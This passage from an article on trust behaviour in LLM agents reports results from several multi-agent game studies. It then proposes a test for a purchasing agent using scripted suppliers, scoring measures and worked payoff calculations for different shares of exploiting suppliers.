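GPT-5.1 had the highest score in all six conditions, ranging from 3.80 coins per agent with a reliable partner to 2.60 when the partner was wrong in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never formed trust, had the lowest in all six, between 0.69 and 1.17. In the games with failures, only 44 percent of Flash's agents survived. Indecision caused 99 percent of the deaths, through random elimination after nobody volunteered, and misplaced trust caused the other 1 percent, through wrong passwords.

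Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or Sonnet scored higher depended on the partner. Gemini scored 3.79 with a reliable partner, almost the same as GPT-5.1, but 1.86 when the partner failed in games 1 and 5. Sonnet scored 3.08 with the reliable partner but never scored below 2.40.

Agents that form more trust do not always do better. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust, yet with a reliable partner it outscored both Claude models because it made few checks to begin with. The rules also favour quick decisions. Every round without a volunteer kills someone, whereas a buyer that waits a day to verify an invoice usually loses very little.

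Chen acknowledges most of the other limits. The experiment used only ten runs for each failure schedule and five with the reliable partner, and the puzzles were one- and two-digit sums. The scripted partner made errors but never schemed, so the experiment doesn't show how these models handle a counterpart that builds trust to abuse it. All six models are also well behind current ones. The method is more useful than the ranking, since it needs only a penalty for checking, a partner with a known script and a copy of the agent without memory for comparison.

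### Six counterparts for a test

The manufacturer can adapt this method to the 10-unit game. It runs the complete agent, including the model, the prompt and the code, against six scripted situations of 20 rounds each:

| Situation | Script | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Returns 15 every time | Keep paying and check less often |
| One slip | Fails in round 9 only | Ask for the cause, then return to normal orders |
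| Clustered failures | Fails in rounds 9 and 10 (in a comparison run, 9 and 15) | Respond to the cause, not just the pattern |
| Reformed | Fails in rounds 1 to 4, then always delivers | Stop paying, then discover the change with a small probe |
| Exploiter | Delivers until round 8 or the first unusually large order, then keeps everything | Lose no more than the stake limit |
| Scarcity | Always delivers, but the agent has only 12 units in rounds 9 to 12 and must keep 8 | Stake at most 4, then resume at once |

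The scripts should change a supplier's behaviour on set dates, not after a set number of orders. If the reformed supplier improved only at the agent's fifth order, an agent that stopped ordering before then would have no improvement to discover. Each run should also include a second supplier that always delivers, so that the tester can see whether the first supplier's failures affect how the agent treats the second.

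Testing an agent against copies of itself is a poor substitute for testing it against these scripts. In Huynh and colleagues' game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time. When Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped paying in the last round, replaced one of the six, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Scripts also let the tester calculate the best possible play. Huynh and colleagues did this for 1,000 games with scripted partners and found that the models played perfectly in 186. In all 186, the best play was the equal share that the models tended to pay anyway. Similarly, an agent that always pays in advance would pass any test that included only reliable suppliers.

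The tester should record four results from each run:

- **Losses to exploitation.** Each payment that a supplier deliberately keeps counts as 10 units. Losses from honest slips go in a separate column.
- **Missed gains.** Each refusal counts as 5 units if the script would have delivered. The agent's logs can't show this figure once it is in service, but in a test the script supplies it.
- **Rounds to recovery.** This is the number of rounds between the last failure and the agent's return to its earlier stake. Runs in which it never returns need their own count, since an average would hide them.
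- **Spillover.** This is the change in the agent's stakes or checks with the innocent second supplier, compared with runs in which the first supplier never failed.

Whether an agent's trust recovers depends on what the counterpart does after failing. Yao and colleagues tested an agent in a game about production levels by making its opponent overproduce once. The agent raised its own output from the cooperative level of 3.75 to 5, and returned to 3.75 as soon as the opponent cut its output to 2.5. That was well below the opponent's fair share, so the cut amounted to compensating the agent. Most suppliers that fail to deliver will simply start delivering again, so the test should include that case as well.

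The payoffs in a test need to match those the agent will face in deployment. *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026) tested five kinds of trust model against 47 scripted opponents. In its version of the game, a player gets 0 for cooperating with a defector and −1 for defecting against one, so giving in to a cheat scores higher than resisting. A high score in that test therefore doesn't show that an agent would protect a buyer's money.

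The results show why a tester should report scores against each type of opponent separately. An agent that relied on its own experience averaged 61.4 points, and one that also used other agents' reports averaged 63.3, not a significant difference. Against opponents that occasionally defect to see what they can get away with, the first agent scored 33.2 and the second scored 50.4.

Ten runs are too few to find rare mistakes reliably. If an agent makes a ruinous payment in 2 percent of runs, a tester has an 82 percent chance of seeing none in ten runs. The tester needs about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Simulated orders cost little to run, so the tester has little reason to stop at ten.

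### Scoring when the share of exploiters is unknown

An evaluator still has to use the four results to choose between policies. For example, a shorter test might have ten orders, where each delivery earns the buyer 5 units more than keeping its money would, and each failure costs it 10. Honest suppliers fail to deliver only the eighth order, while exploiters keep every second payment without delivering.

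A strict agent stops ordering permanently after one failure. With an honest supplier, it gains 35 units on seven deliveries, loses 10 and then misses two good orders, for a total of 25. With an exploiter, it gains 5, loses 10 and stops, for a total of −5.

A lenient agent stops paying a supplier only after two failures in a row. It earns 35 units with an honest supplier. An exploiter never fails twice in a row, so the lenient agent keeps paying it. The agent gains 25 units from five deliveries and loses 50 to five thefts, a net loss of 25.

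If a share e of suppliers are exploiters, the average scores are 25 − 30e for the strict agent and 35 − 60e for the lenient one:

| Share of exploiters | Strict | Lenient | Never pay in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5 | 32 | 0 |
| 20% | 19 | 23 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | −2 | −19 | 0 |

The lenient agent is better when fewer than a third of suppliers are exploiters, and the strict agent is better when between a third and five-sixths are. Above five-sixths, the buyer shouldn't pay in advance. The two agents would therefore rank differently in a market of established firms than on an anonymous website, even if they were tested in the same way.

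These boundaries depend on details of the script. If the honest supplier's one failure is equally likely to fall on any of the ten orders, the strict agent averages only 12.5 units with honest suppliers, and the lenient agent stays ahead until 53 percent of suppliers are exploiters. The tester should therefore vary the timing of failures from run to run.

The test can also help designers find a better policy. An agent that stops ordering after two failures in total would make 35 units with the honest supplier and lose only 10 to the exploiter. It would do better than the lenient agent whenever there are exploiters, and better than the strict agent as long as exploiters make up less than two-thirds of suppliers. Over a hundred orders, though, even a good supplier will fail twice, so the agent would need some way to stop counting old failures.

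In experiments with real models, too, how well a model does depends on the population. In one public goods game with contracts, Tewolde and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B scored second best of six models when all were equally common, but second worst after the more successful models had multiplied. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied whoever earned more. With only six players and a 90 percent risk of disaster, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. Groups formed by copying reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups of models chosen at random. With 30 players, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed its fair share. A contest among a few agents can therefore reward whichever one does best at the others' expense.

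A buyer seldom knows the exact share of exploiters, so it should calculate the scores for a range of plausible shares and look for a policy that does reasonably well across them. If the manufacturer thinks the share is between 5 and 20 percent, the lenient agent scores higher than the strict one at both ends, so the exact figure doesn't matter. If the range is 20 to 50 percent, the strict agent is safer, because it scores 4 units lower than the lenient one at 20 percent but 5 units higher at 50 percent.

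Some results shouldn't be averaged with the rest. An agent that breaks its reserve under scarcity or exceeds its stake limit should fail the test, however much it earns elsewhere.

Once the agent is in service, the company can keep measuring part of its trust behaviour from the agent's logs. Chen suggests tracking which agents check which others, because agents can keep making extra checks long after the fault behind a burst of failures is fixed. In a purchasing agent's log, this would appear as a run of small orders or demands for proof sent to suppliers that had delivered every time.
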